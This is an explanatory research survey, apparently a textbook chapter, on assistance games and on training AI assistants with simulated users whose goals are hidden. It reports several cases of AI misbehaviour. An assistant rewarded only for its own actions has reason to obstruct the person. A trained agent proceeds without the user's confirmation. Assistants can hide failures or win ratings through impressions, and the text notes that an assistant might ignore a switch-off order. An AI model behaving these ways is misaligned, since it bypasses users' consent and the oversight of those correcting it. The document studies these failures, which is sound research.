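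QMDP assumes that uncertainty about the human's reward disappears after the next step, and in some games this is exactly right. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's signalling method is a two-player version of QMDP, and in their block-building task, a perfectly rational teacher's next move reveals which shape the teacher wants.

### PPO and the assistant that did nothing

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an assumption about when the uncertainty will end. If asking tends to lead to higher returns, training should make the policy ask more often. The policy needs some record of the past, so designers often use a recurrent network, which passes a set of numbers from each step to the next. Training can make those numbers summarize the evidence, much as a belief would. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

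PPO runs the current policy for a while and compares the return after each action with the return that the network had predicted. The difference is the action's advantage, $A$. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep one lucky batch from changing the policy too much, it maximizes the average of

$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right),$$

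where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Laidlaw and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so PPO gains nothing from making a good action more than 20% likelier in one round of updates.

PPO easily learned to build houses in the Minecraft game when the network could see the plan. When only the simulated person could see it, the trained assistant built 0% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to a noisy training signal. Because the reward is shared, the return after one of the assistant's actions also depends on everything the person does next. Even a sensible guess, such as placing a block that has a 70% chance of being right, loses a point 30% of the time. Long episodes add more noise.

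Early in training, placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points. If a correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, placing a block gains points on average only if it is correct more than half the time, and an untrained network almost never does that well. Doing nothing scores zero, so the policy gradually shifts towards doing nothing. The assistant then rarely places a block, so it has few chances to learn when placing one would gain points.

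### Partial fixes

Laidlaw and colleagues made three cumulative changes, and the share of the house built by the assistant rose to 2.2%, then 3.5%, then 7.2%.

First they removed the network's memory. The right action depends on the past, but some of that history is visible in the current state because the network's inputs record which player last changed each block. Next, they rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which removes the noise from the person's actions. Finally, they added a training signal that compares each block the assistant places with the type the plan specifies there, so the network learns even from wrong blocks. They phased this signal out over the first two million steps.

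The smaller gains may not be reliable. In a larger set of 21 PPO variants, the one with the first two changes built 0.0% of the house instead of 3.5%, and only two of the 21 built more than 1%. Training the network to also predict the plan didn't help, and the best variant's share fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. A PPO policy doesn't use such predictions to plan, so better predictions don't necessarily lead to better actions.

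Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions also changes its objective, and can give it a reason to stop the person from acting. Suppose the assistant can either work beside the person, placing 30 correct blocks while the person places 50, or get in the person's way and place 40 by itself. Getting in the way lowers the shared reward from 80 to 40 but raises the assistant's own reward from 30 to 40. When rewarded only for its own actions, the assistant also gets no credit for making the person's work easier. Laidlaw and colleagues' final algorithm therefore keeps the shared reward.

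### How AssistanceZero plans

The final algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, whose search requires the next state and reward for each action. The assistant can't compute either when the goal is hidden, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on $\theta$. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to predict the person's actions and $\theta$.

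The network reads the history $h$ and has four outputs:

- a policy $\pi^\phi(a^R \mid h)$, which suggests actions for the assistant;
- a value $\hat V^\phi(h)$, which estimates the return from here on;
- a goal prediction $\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h)$, which serves as the belief;
- a prediction of the person's next action, $\hat p^\phi(a^H \mid h)$.

The symbol $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. In Minecraft, the reward for placing a block depends only on what the plan has at that location, so a separate goal prediction for each location is enough to compute the expected reward.

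Before each of the assistant's actions, a Monte Carlo tree search tries out possible futures. Each trial runs as follows.

1. Starting from the current history, the search picks an action for the assistant. It uses the same formula as the piKL human models, with the assistant's own policy in place of the clone's.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's prediction.
3. It applies the game's known rules to both actions and adds the result to the history, which gives a longer history $h'$.
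4. It estimates the reward for that step by averaging over the belief:
$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta \hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h')\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$
5. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that no earlier trial has reached. There it takes the network's value estimate instead of searching further, and uses the total to update its estimates for the actions that led there.

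During training, the search runs 100 trials before each action. The assistant then chooses an action at random, favouring those the search tried most often. Because there are many possible actions, the search first chooses a type of action, such as placing a block, and then the location and block type.

This search can account for the value of asking a question. When it simulates asking in the cake-and-pie example, about 66% of the replies are "cake" and the rest are "pie". The network processes each reply as part of the longer history and updates its belief, which lets the assistant cook more reliably. With accurate predictions and enough trials, the search values asking at 0.7. Waiting doesn't change the belief, so it is worth at most 0.65. QMDP errs by assuming that the uncertainty will disappear, whereas this search predicts how much will remain.

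### Reducing noise in the search

The reward formula adds some unnecessary noise because the belief after a simulated step depends on which action the search sampled for the person. In the earlier wall example, the assistant initially believes there is a 20% chance that the person wants low walls, so breaking a top block has an expected reward of −0.6.

At the same moment, the simulated person has an 11.6% chance of breaking a top block elsewhere. If they do, the belief in low walls rises to 86% and the assistant's action looks worth about +0.72. If they don't, the belief falls to 11% and the action looks worth about −0.77. The average, weighted by probability, is −0.6, but any single trial gives one of the two more extreme values.

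In Minecraft the reward splits into a part for the person's action and a part for the assistant's, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the two parts separately:

$$\hat R = \sum_\theta \hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h')\, R^H(s, a^H; \theta) + \sum_\theta \hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h)\, R^R(s, a^R; \theta).$$

The assistant's part now uses the belief from before the step, so the action is worth −0.6 in every trial. This doesn't bias the result, because the assistant chose its action without seeing $\theta$ or the person's next move. The person's part still needs the updated belief, because people choose their actions based on the goal. With the old belief, the search would assign the person's correction a value of −0.6, as if it were probably a mistake.

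### What the network learns from

Training alternates between playing and learning. In each round, the assistant plays 64 steps in each of 256 simulated worlds. The program stores the results along with those of earlier rounds, and trains the network on a sample of them. There are 500 rounds. Let $G_t$ be the return from step $t$ onwards, and $\hat p^{\text{old}}$ the goal prediction that the network made when it first played that step. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the average over steps of

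$$\begin{aligned}
&\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{\text{search}} \parallel \pi^\phi) + \lambda_2 (\hat V^\phi - G_t)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat p^\phi(\theta) \\
&\quad + \lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p^\phi \parallel \hat p^{\text{old}}) - \lambda_5 \log \hat p^\phi(a^H).
\end{aligned}$$

(To keep the formula short, it leaves out the history $h_t$, on which all the network's outputs depend.)

| Term | What it trains the network to do | Weight |
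|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_1$ | choose the actions that the search chose | 1 |
| $\lambda_2$ | predict the return that followed | 0.01 |
| $\lambda_3$ | predict the episode's real goal | 3 |
| $\lambda_4$ | keep its goal predictions close to the old ones | rises from 0 to 30 |
| $\lambda_5$ | predict what the person did | 1 |

The $\lambda_1$ term lets the policy learn from the search results. The better policy then guides later searches towards more promising actions, and the value estimate lets a search stop before the end of the episode.

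The $\lambda_3$ term trains the network to form sensible beliefs about $\theta$ without giving it Bayes' rule. In the cake-and-pie simulator, 79% of the people who say "pie" want pie. Over many episodes, the network minimizes its loss after that reply by predicting a 79% chance that the person wants pie, the same answer Bayes' rule gives. This term uses the real $\theta$ only as a label. The $\lambda_5$ term similarly trains the network on how the human model behaves, without giving it the model's formula.

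The $\lambda_4$ term keeps the network's goal predictions close to its earlier ones. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the predictions tended to overfit to the most recent houses. The stored data cover about 1,000 steps from each world, less than one full-length episode, so they probably include only a few hundred houses at a time. The term makes it harder for the network to memorize these houses. In a smaller test, removing the term reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25% to 18%, although the margins of error overlapped. Removing memory reduced the share to about zero.

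### Results against PPO

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant for 1,000 episodes on houses that were not used in training. The simulated person was a model trained to imitate real players.

| Assistant | House completed by the pair | Blocks the person placed or broke | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
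| … and rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … and trained on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search in the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person did 21% less building work and the pair still finished more of the house. The assistant did just as well when it used only the policy output, with no search, so extra computation during the test can't explain its advantage over PPO. The search matters during training, where it gives the policy better actions to imitate. Tests with search used only 20 trials per action, about as many as an ordinary graphics card could run in real time.

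AssistanceZero trained on about 8.2 million steps of play and PPO on about 4.9 million, and AssistanceZero also ran a search before every action, so the comparison doesn't show which algorithm makes better use of computation. It also doesn't prove that PPO failed for the reasons Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, because AssistanceZero adds search, goal prediction and reuse of old data all at once. But PPO succeeded when the plans were visible, which suggests that the hidden goal was the difficulty.

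### Later algorithms

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of coming close to the best response, and no independent replication of it seems to have appeared. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for their algorithms, but only for repeated rounds with one action each, and their assistant sees the reward after every round.

AssistanceZero learns to predict goals from episodes in which the simulator knows the answer. Recordings of real people often lack such labels. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a language model to infer goals without them. The model watches someone act and lists several possible goals $m_i$ with probabilities $q_i$. A planner or another language model then estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each goal and, in some tasks, how plausible the goal was to begin with. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model with

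$$\sum_i q_i \log\left[P(\text{actions} \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\right] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i.$$

The first sum rewards goals that explain the person's behaviour. The second part is the entropy of the probabilities in the list, which rewards the model for spreading them out. For a given list of goals, the reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. In the cake-and-pie example, after a reply of "cake", the products inside the logarithm are 0.63 for cake and 0.03 for pie, so the best probabilities are 95.5% and 4.5%. Without the entropy, the best choice would be to put 100% on cake.

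A separate planner uses the trained model's list of goals to choose the assistant's actions. In a simulated household, a small model trained this way helped a person finish chores 19.1% faster. The gain dropped to 10.3% when the model could list only one goal, and to 5.2% when the reward left out the entropy. In a test with 12 people, the trained model gave a speedup of 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the same model before training. The general-purpose model Gemini-3-Flash gave a speedup of 23.4%, which was not significantly different from the trained model's.

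Results in a simpler grid world show that stable predictions also matter. The trained models gave speedups of 23% and 24.5%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave none, because their predictions of the goal changed so often that the assistant kept changing direction and never picked anything up in time. Zhang and colleagues used these two models without extended reasoning because the assistant had to act in real time.

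Like AssistanceZero, this approach separates prediction from action, but it loses some of the advantages of the assistance game. The language model's reward depends on how well it explains behaviour, not on whether the help was useful. In the general form of the method, the assistant averages what it would do if each goal were known, so like QMDP it assigns no value to asking a question.

### Finding out why training failed

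An assistant that does nothing may have failed to learn how to build, or it may have learned to build but not how to act under uncertainty. The designer can tell which by training a second assistant that sees $\theta$. If that one fails too, the hidden goal isn't the main problem. In a tiny task such as cake and pie, the designer can also work out the best policy by hand and compare it with what the algorithm learns.

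| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant does nothing | Early attempts mostly lose points | Train a copy that sees $\theta$, and count how often early actions earn a reward |
| It waits when it should ask | The planner assumes that the uncertainty will soon disappear | Compare its values for waiting and asking in a small task with a known answer |
| It keeps changing direction | Its goal predictions are unstable | Record the predictions next to the actions, and see whether they change without new evidence |
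| It commits to one goal too early | Its belief is overconfident | Among the cases where it is 90% sure, count how often it is right |
| It predicts training goals well but new ones badly | It has memorized recent goals | Compare prediction loss on training goals and held-out goals |
| Its own score rises but the pair achieves less | The reward counts only its own actions | Measure the shared reward, and compare the person's progress with and without the assistant |
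| It acts well with search but badly without | The policy has not learned to imitate the search | Compare the actions that each would choose after the same histories |

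## Training language-model assistants with simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a similar method could train chat assistants, with one language model simulating the user and another acting as the judge. Lawrence Chan concluded in 2026 that assistance games had proved too hard to apply to large models.

Several research groups have trained language-model assistants in conversations with simulated users whose goals are hidden from them. The assistants keep no explicit belief about the user's goal and do no search, so these projects use the structure of an assistance game without the algorithms designed for it. In that respect, they fit Chan's conclusion.

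### A conversation as an assistance game

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses a setup that matches nearly every part of the assistance game, and cites Fern and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues for the hidden goal.

| Assistance game | Conversation |
|---|---|
| reward parameters $\theta$ | a written intent, such as "rewrite a text concisely" |
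| reward prior | the intents behind a large set of real chats |
| human model | a user simulator, which reads the intent and the messages so far |
| history | the messages so far |
| assistant's action | one reply |
| reward | a score from a judge that reads the intent and the whole conversation |

The intents come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. A language model summarized what the person in each conversation was trying to do. In training, the simulator and the judge see this summary, but the assistant sees only the messages. Simulated conversations can last up to five exchanges, and 91% of those in WildChat are no longer than that.

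Because the assistant starts out as a language model that can already answer questions, it avoids the failure of the PPO-trained assistant in Minecraft, which learned to do nothing.

The reward is the main departure from the theory. No program can check a cover letter against a plan the way it can check a Minecraft house, so Suh and colleagues use two language models to score each conversation from 0 to 10 for how well it serves the intent, how useful it is and how clear it is. They average the two scores, but the result is only a proxy for the true reward. To reduce the risk that an assistant merely learns what those two models score highly, the researchers used three other models as judges in their main automated test.

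The written intent also leaves many details unspecified. Someone who wants a blog post usually has a reader and a tone in mind, but a one-sentence summary may mention neither. The simulator then has to invent these details during the conversation, and the judge has no independent record of them. In the Minecraft game, by contrast, $\theta$ specifies the correct block for every location.

### Learning from groups of conversations

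Suh and colleagues train the assistant with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that doesn't need a network to predict returns. Instead, it runs several conversations from the same starting point and compares their scores. If conversation $i$ scores $R_i$, and the group has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose five conversations about the same intent score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the advantages run from about −1.4 to +1.4. Training makes everything the assistant wrote in the best conversation more likely and everything it wrote in the worst less likely, within limits set by PPO's clipping. Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations and took three days on eight GPUs.

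The comparison is fair only if the conversations in a group are equally difficult. When Suh and colleagues gave their simulated users different personalities, they used the same personality throughout each group so that the assistant wouldn't be penalized for getting an impatient user.

Dividing by the standard deviation can cause problems when the goal is hidden. In the cake-and-pie example, asking a question first is worth 0.7 on average and making cake at once is worth 0.4. Suppose that in a group of four episodes with the same person, the assistant asks first in two and makes cake at once in the other two, and that both replies are right.

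| Person wants | Scores when the assistant asks | Scores when it doesn't | Advantage of asking | Advantage of not asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0.9, 0.9 | 1, 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Pie | 0.9, 0.9 | −1, −1 | +1 | −1 |

After the division, losing 0.1 by asking counts as much as gaining 1.9. Because 70% of people want cake, training wrongly pushes the assistant away from asking. Including the occasional wrong reply doesn't change this. If the formula only subtracted the mean, training would, on average, push the assistant towards asking. Real conversations are less extreme than this example, which shows only that the bias is possible.

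GRPO also gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. A good question early on and a clumsy sentence at the end get the same advantage, and only averaging over many conversations can separate their effects on the reward.

### Rewarding what a reply leads to

Shortly before Laidlaw and colleagues published their proposal, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had trained an assistant with a method that credits each reply separately. They argue that RLHF usually scores one reply at a time, which gives a model little reason to ask a question whose benefit comes later. Their method scores a reply by simulating what happens next. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the reply and $f$ a possible continuation, the reward is

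$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[R^*(h, m, f; \theta)\right].$$

This plays the same role as the value $Q$ of an action in an ordinary decision problem. The score $R^*$ for a whole conversation has three parts. The first compares the final document, program or answer with a reference solution. The second subtracts up to one point for length, because people have to read and write the text. The third is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

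The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini to play the user in the continuations. They gave it the goal and instructed it to behave like a person, for example by starting with vague requests and sometimes making mistakes. Simulating two further exchanges gave a good balance between quality and cost.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The trained model first asks which tool to use and how to handle errors. A judge that looks only at the immediate reply rates the code higher. A test of the code gives both replies zero, because the code is wrong and the question doesn't contain an answer yet. The question scores much higher when the score accounts for the rest of the conversation, because it leads to a correct function.

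Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way. The best baseline was the same model instructed to ask questions when needed. With simulated users, one trained version raised the share of working programs from the baseline's 11% to 13%, and the share of correct maths answers from 12.5% to 16.5%. Its documents were also slightly more similar to the reference texts.

The training also taught the model to ask for clarification more often, even when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16%, and in 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%.

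In a test with 201 people who wrote short documents, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. It also saved time compared with the model that was only instructed to ask questions. One participant complained that this model "asked me the same questions over and over". Some people said the trained assistant also made them repeat information.

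*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SWEET-RL, a 2025 method in which a second network scores each turn with access to a reference solution that the assistant cannot see. Like AssistanceZero's goal labels, SWEET-RL uses $\theta$ to train the assistant without showing $\theta$ to the policy. UserRL, also from 2025, uses simulated users to train assistants that use software tools across a range of tasks.

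### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues wanted to know how much the simulator matters, so they changed it and kept everything else the same. The assistant always began as a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the same judges and the same algorithm. They tried four simulators, all built on one 14-billion-parameter model:

- a model with instructions to play a person, almost the same as those Wu and colleagues had used;
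- the same, but with the first message taken from a real chat;
- the same again, but with a randomly chosen personality, such as someone who is impatient or makes a lot of typing errors;
- a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the users' side of about 270,000 WildChat conversations, also starting from a real first message.

The fine-tuned simulator is the conversational version of behaviour cloning. Much like the Overcooked clones that got stuck, it sometimes repeated its previous message, and the program then made it try again with more randomness.

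The researchers first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real chats. Each assistant writes one reply per request, and judges check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
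| Role-playing, real first message and personality | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Most of the improvement among the role-playing simulators came from the real first message. Adding personalities made no clear difference, as the assistant trained with them won 51% of comparisons with the one trained without them.

Using a larger model to role-play the user didn't help much. Assistants trained with a newer role-playing simulator of 32 billion parameters met 59.2% of requirements, which was not a statistically significant gain over 57.7%. Fine-tuned simulators did improve with size. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of requirements. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a real user, while a larger fine-tuned model captures more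 of how users write.

The fine-tuned simulator helped most with open-ended requests. Compared with plain role-playing, it raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. It made no significant difference in maths or coding. Success in those two areas depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve the problem, which doesn't improve from talking to a more realistic user.

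### What people preferred

In the test with real people, 283 participants each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. At every turn, they chose between side-by-side replies from two assistants, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. Each conversation lasted at least five turns.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
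| Role-play-trained against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned-simulator-trained against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned-simulator-trained against role-play-trained | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator made no detectable difference to people, while training with the fine-tuned one gave a modest but clear improvement. Participants often described the better assistant's writing as natural and attentive to the conversation, although some found it too long or too literary.

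The study used the plainest version of the role-playing simulator, which invents its own first message, so part of the difference may come from the real first messages rather than from the fine-tuning. The shared conversation also hides some of the benefit of asking, because when one assistant asks a useful question, both can use the person's answer on the next turn.

Wu and colleagues found that training an assistant with a role-playing simulator clearly benefited people, so role-playing can work. Their assistant was larger, their reward included a comparison with a reference solution, and their participants rated a whole session with one assistant instead of choosing between replies. No experiment has yet tested which of these differences explains their result.

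### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

A designer who tested only with the simulator used in training would have missed the problem. Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with several simulators, much as Laidlaw and colleagues had done with their Minecraft human models, and recorded the judges' scores out of 100.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing | Trained with role-playing and personalities | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
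|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When tested with its own simulator, the assistant trained on plain role-playing gained 20 points and appeared as good as any other. With the fine-tuned simulators, it scored about 10 points below the best assistant, and people did not prefer it to the untrained model. The last row is the fairest test because no assistant had trained with that simulator. However, the same judge models scored the assistants during training, so the gains may partly reflect those models' scoring tendencies.

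In another comparison, the gap between assistants widened as the conversation went on. Role-playing users stayed cooperative and well organized, while the fine-tuned simulator sent harder follow-up messages that an assistant trained with role-playing had not encountered.

A fine-tuned simulator can also encounter messages unlike those in its training data. It learned how people reply to ChatGPT, but the assistant in training may start to write things that ChatGPT never wrote. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, or collecting new human data as the assistant changes. Short simulations would make it harder for the assistant to learn to ask questions that help only much later in the conversation.

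The results leave some doubt about whether simulation is worth the trouble for ordinary chat. The researchers also trained an assistant without a simulator, by showing it the start of real conversations and scoring its next reply. It met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, nearly the same as the 61.5% for the best simulator of that size. WildBench favours this method because it also tests a single reply to a fixed conversation. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did better, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The study with people did not include the assistant trained without a simulator.

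### Users whose answers go missing

Real users often leave out details, so Bao and colleagues tested whether training with less informative simulated users would improve an assistant. A program split each user message after the first into sentences and replaced each sentence, with a probability of 20% or 40%, by a note that it was inaudible. If the user said "The order number is W2378156", the assistant might receive only the note. The simulator's input didn't show which sentences had been replaced, just as a real user may believe they have been clear.

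The assistants had to use software tools, either to handle customer requests for an online shop or to book restaurants, hotels and trains. In the shop task, a program checks whether the final database is correct, so the reward depends on whether the goal was met rather than on a judge's opinion. This makes the task closer to a true assistance game.

Bao and colleagues trained Qwen models of two sizes with GRPO. The table shows how often they completed the task.

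| Model and task | Trained on full replies: full test | Trained on full replies: 40% missing in test | Trained with 40% missing: full test | Trained with 40% missing: 40% missing in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, shop | 53.9% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 39.2% |
| 4B, bookings | 85.5% | 74.6% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| 2B, shop | 40.2% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 38.9% |
| 2B, bookings | 74.9% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 62.1% |

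Every assistant did worse when sentences were missing, and training with missing sentences did not reliably help. The 2B model gained 5.6 points on the shop task, but the evaluation was noisy and the gain was not statistically clear. Mixing different amounts of missing text in training, or increasing the amount gradually, did not reliably help either.

Small differences in these scores mean little because scores vary so much between training runs. Three runs with identical settings on the booking task scored 69.1%, 71.8% and 75.2%, a spread of 6.1 points. Many configurations had only one run.

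### Why asking more didn't help

When Bao and colleagues told the assistants that replies might be incomplete, the assistants asked for missing information five times as often after a gap but did no better. Success rose by 1.9 points for an untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for a trained one, and both changes were within the noise.

To find out what would help, the researchers went back to 150 points in booking conversations where a needed detail seemed to have gone missing, and continued each conversation from there in several ways.

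| What happened next | Gain in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| The assistant received the full reply | 11.0 |
| It asked the user to repeat themselves once | 4.5 |
| It was told which booking details were missing | 1.5 |
| It asked every time something was missing | 1.3 |

Asking one question at the right moment helped much more than asking constantly, but it recovered only 41% of the loss. A later check found labelling errors in 45 of the 150 cases. In the 105 correctly labelled cases, one question recovered 25%. The assistants also often failed to act on information about what was missing.

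In the shop task, training also made the assistant more likely to act without the user's confirmation. When the sentence confirming an action was missing from the user's reply, the untrained 4B model asked again 74% of the time. After training on full replies, it went ahead without confirmation 78% of the time. The reward depended only on the final database, so making sure the user had agreed did not increase it.

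### Comparing turns that reach the same point

Bao and colleagues then changed how training assigns credit. Before each action, the assistant writes a short record, hidden from the user, of what the task needs, what is still missing and what the assistant has tried. Their method, STAGPO, uses these records to match turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation. In the booking task, two turns match if they involve the same kind of booking, the same kinds of detail are known, and the last tool call had the same kind of result. The values of those details can differ, so one user may want Friday and another Saturday.

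STAGPO then compares what happened after those turns. If conversation $i$ lasts $T_i$ turns and earns $R_i$, a turn at step $t$ has the discounted return $G_{i,t} = \gamma^{T_i - t} R_i$, with $\gamma = 0.95$. The turn's total advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \frac{G_{i,t} - \bar{G}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the average return of the matching turns. (The method also limits the second term to between −3 and 3, and leaves it out if fewer than three conversations match.) The first term is ordinary GRPO. The second asks whether this turn worked out better than other turns in the same situation.

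Suppose four of eight conversations succeed, and in three of the eight the assistant has to book a restaurant but hasn't been told the day. In the first, it asks for the day and succeeds three turns later. In the second, it asks and succeeds five turns later. In the third, it books without the day and fails. GRPO gives the first two conversations +1 and the third −1. The second term adds 0.63, 0.46 and −1.09 at this point, so training puts extra weight on the choice between asking for the day and booking without it.

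The table shows the 2B model's results on the booking task after training with 40% of sentences missing. The warm-up was fine-tuning on 33 of the model's own conversations.

| Method | Success, 40% missing | Success, full replies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no warm-up | 72.0% | 78.7% |
| GRPO, with warm-up | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, with warm-up and written record | 60.1% | 69.0% |
| STAGPO, no warm-up | 67.1% | 74.8% |
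| STAGPO, with warm-up | 76.8% | 84.1% |

The record helped only when used to compare turns, and STAGPO beat plain GRPO only after the warm-up. The record doesn't have to be accurate, as long as the assistant describes similar situations in the same way. Rewarding accurate records had not helped, because accuracy was unrelated to success.

STAGPO's three runs scored between 75.7% and 77.4%, all above the best GRPO run of 75.2%, so the improvement is probably not just luck. The 4B model also improved, from 74.8% with GRPO to 81.5% with STAGPO, but each method was run only once. On the shop task, the 2B model scored 40.6% with STAGPO, hardly better than the 39.6% from GRPO with the same warm-up.

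Training on incomplete replies helped fairly little. When sentences were missing from users' replies, STAGPO assistants trained only on full replies scored 72.9% (2B model) and 80.8% (4B model). Training on incomplete replies raised those scores by 3.9 and 0.7 points. Real users may also be harder to serve than these simulated ones, because when people forget to mention something, their replies contain no note marking the omission.

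### Simulated users that rate the assistant

A simulator can also supply the reward. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators that evaluate each of the assistant's replies before responding. The evaluation, which the assistant never sees, includes a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and whether the assistant followed the instructions. A disappointed user may just rephrase the request, so the next message alone may not show what they thought of the reply.

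WildChat doesn't record users' thoughts, so Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed them from each conversation and the user's next message. The researchers then trained Gemma models of three sizes to simulate users by producing both the evaluation and the message. On 909 conversations that people had scored, the simulators' ratings correlated with people's scores at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models that were only instructed to play a user. The improvement was significant for the two smaller sizes. Correlations of this size leave most of the variation in people's scores unexplained.

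Next, they trained a small Qwen assistant with GRPO, using conversations of up to three exchanges, and tested it on WildBench.

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Requirements met | Computation ($10^{19}$ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.8% | – |
| Role-playing | separate judge | 39.8% | 5.3 |
| Role-playing | simulator | 40.5% | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned, no evaluations | separate judge | 40.6% | 5.3 |
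| Fine-tuned, with evaluations | separate judge | 41.1% | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned, with evaluations | simulator | 41.4% | 2.5 |

Using the simulator's own ratings cut the computation by more than half without making the assistant worse. The differences in quality are too small to rank the methods, since standard deviations across repeated tests were as high as one percentage point. With a separate judge, the advantage of fine-tuning over role-playing was 0.8 points, compared with 4.9 points in the experiment by Suh and colleagues when both simulators began with real messages. The simulators here were smaller and the conversations shorter, which may explain part of the difference.

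Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to improve the simulators. *MIMESIS* (2026) compared two starting points on 23 tasks. When training began from an ordinary pretrained model, performance on many tasks soon got worse. Performance was generally more stable when the model had first trained on text from the user's side of conversations. Each comparison used only one run.

Letting the simulated user give the reward moves the method further from an assistance game. Naous and colleagues limited the user's thoughts to things a person could notice, such as a missing section or the wrong format. This makes the simulator more realistic, but it also means the assistant earns reward for the impression it makes on the user. A simulated user who cannot see a bug gives the same rating whether or not the assistant fixes it, unlike the hidden tests in Laidlaw and colleagues' coding example.

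## Unwanted behaviour from an optimal assistant

Most of the failures so far came from a fault in the setup, such as a model of the person that sets their error rate too low or a judge that rewards a good impression. But even with the right reward and an optimal policy, an assistant may hide information, ignore an order to switch off, or change what the person wants.

### Hiding information to help

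In the basic game both players see the whole state of the world apart from $\theta$, but in practice each sees things the other doesn't. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines when an assistant that fully shares the human's goal would reduce what the human can see. In the paper, an action counts as interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same reward, but given the human more information.

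Often the best assistant reveals information instead of hiding it. In one example, the assistant tries to install software on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then do nothing or run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on first, the human can see whether the installation worked and runs the experiment only if it did, which gives the pair an average reward of 0.5. An assistant trained on ratings might instead gain by hiding a failed installation.

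Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for the assistant to interfere. One is that the assistant knows something it has no other way to convey. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the assistant can see which versions will work with the rest of the system. The assistant can only remove entries from the list. If one of four available versions works, a human who picks at random from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time. If the assistant removes the other three, the human always succeeds.

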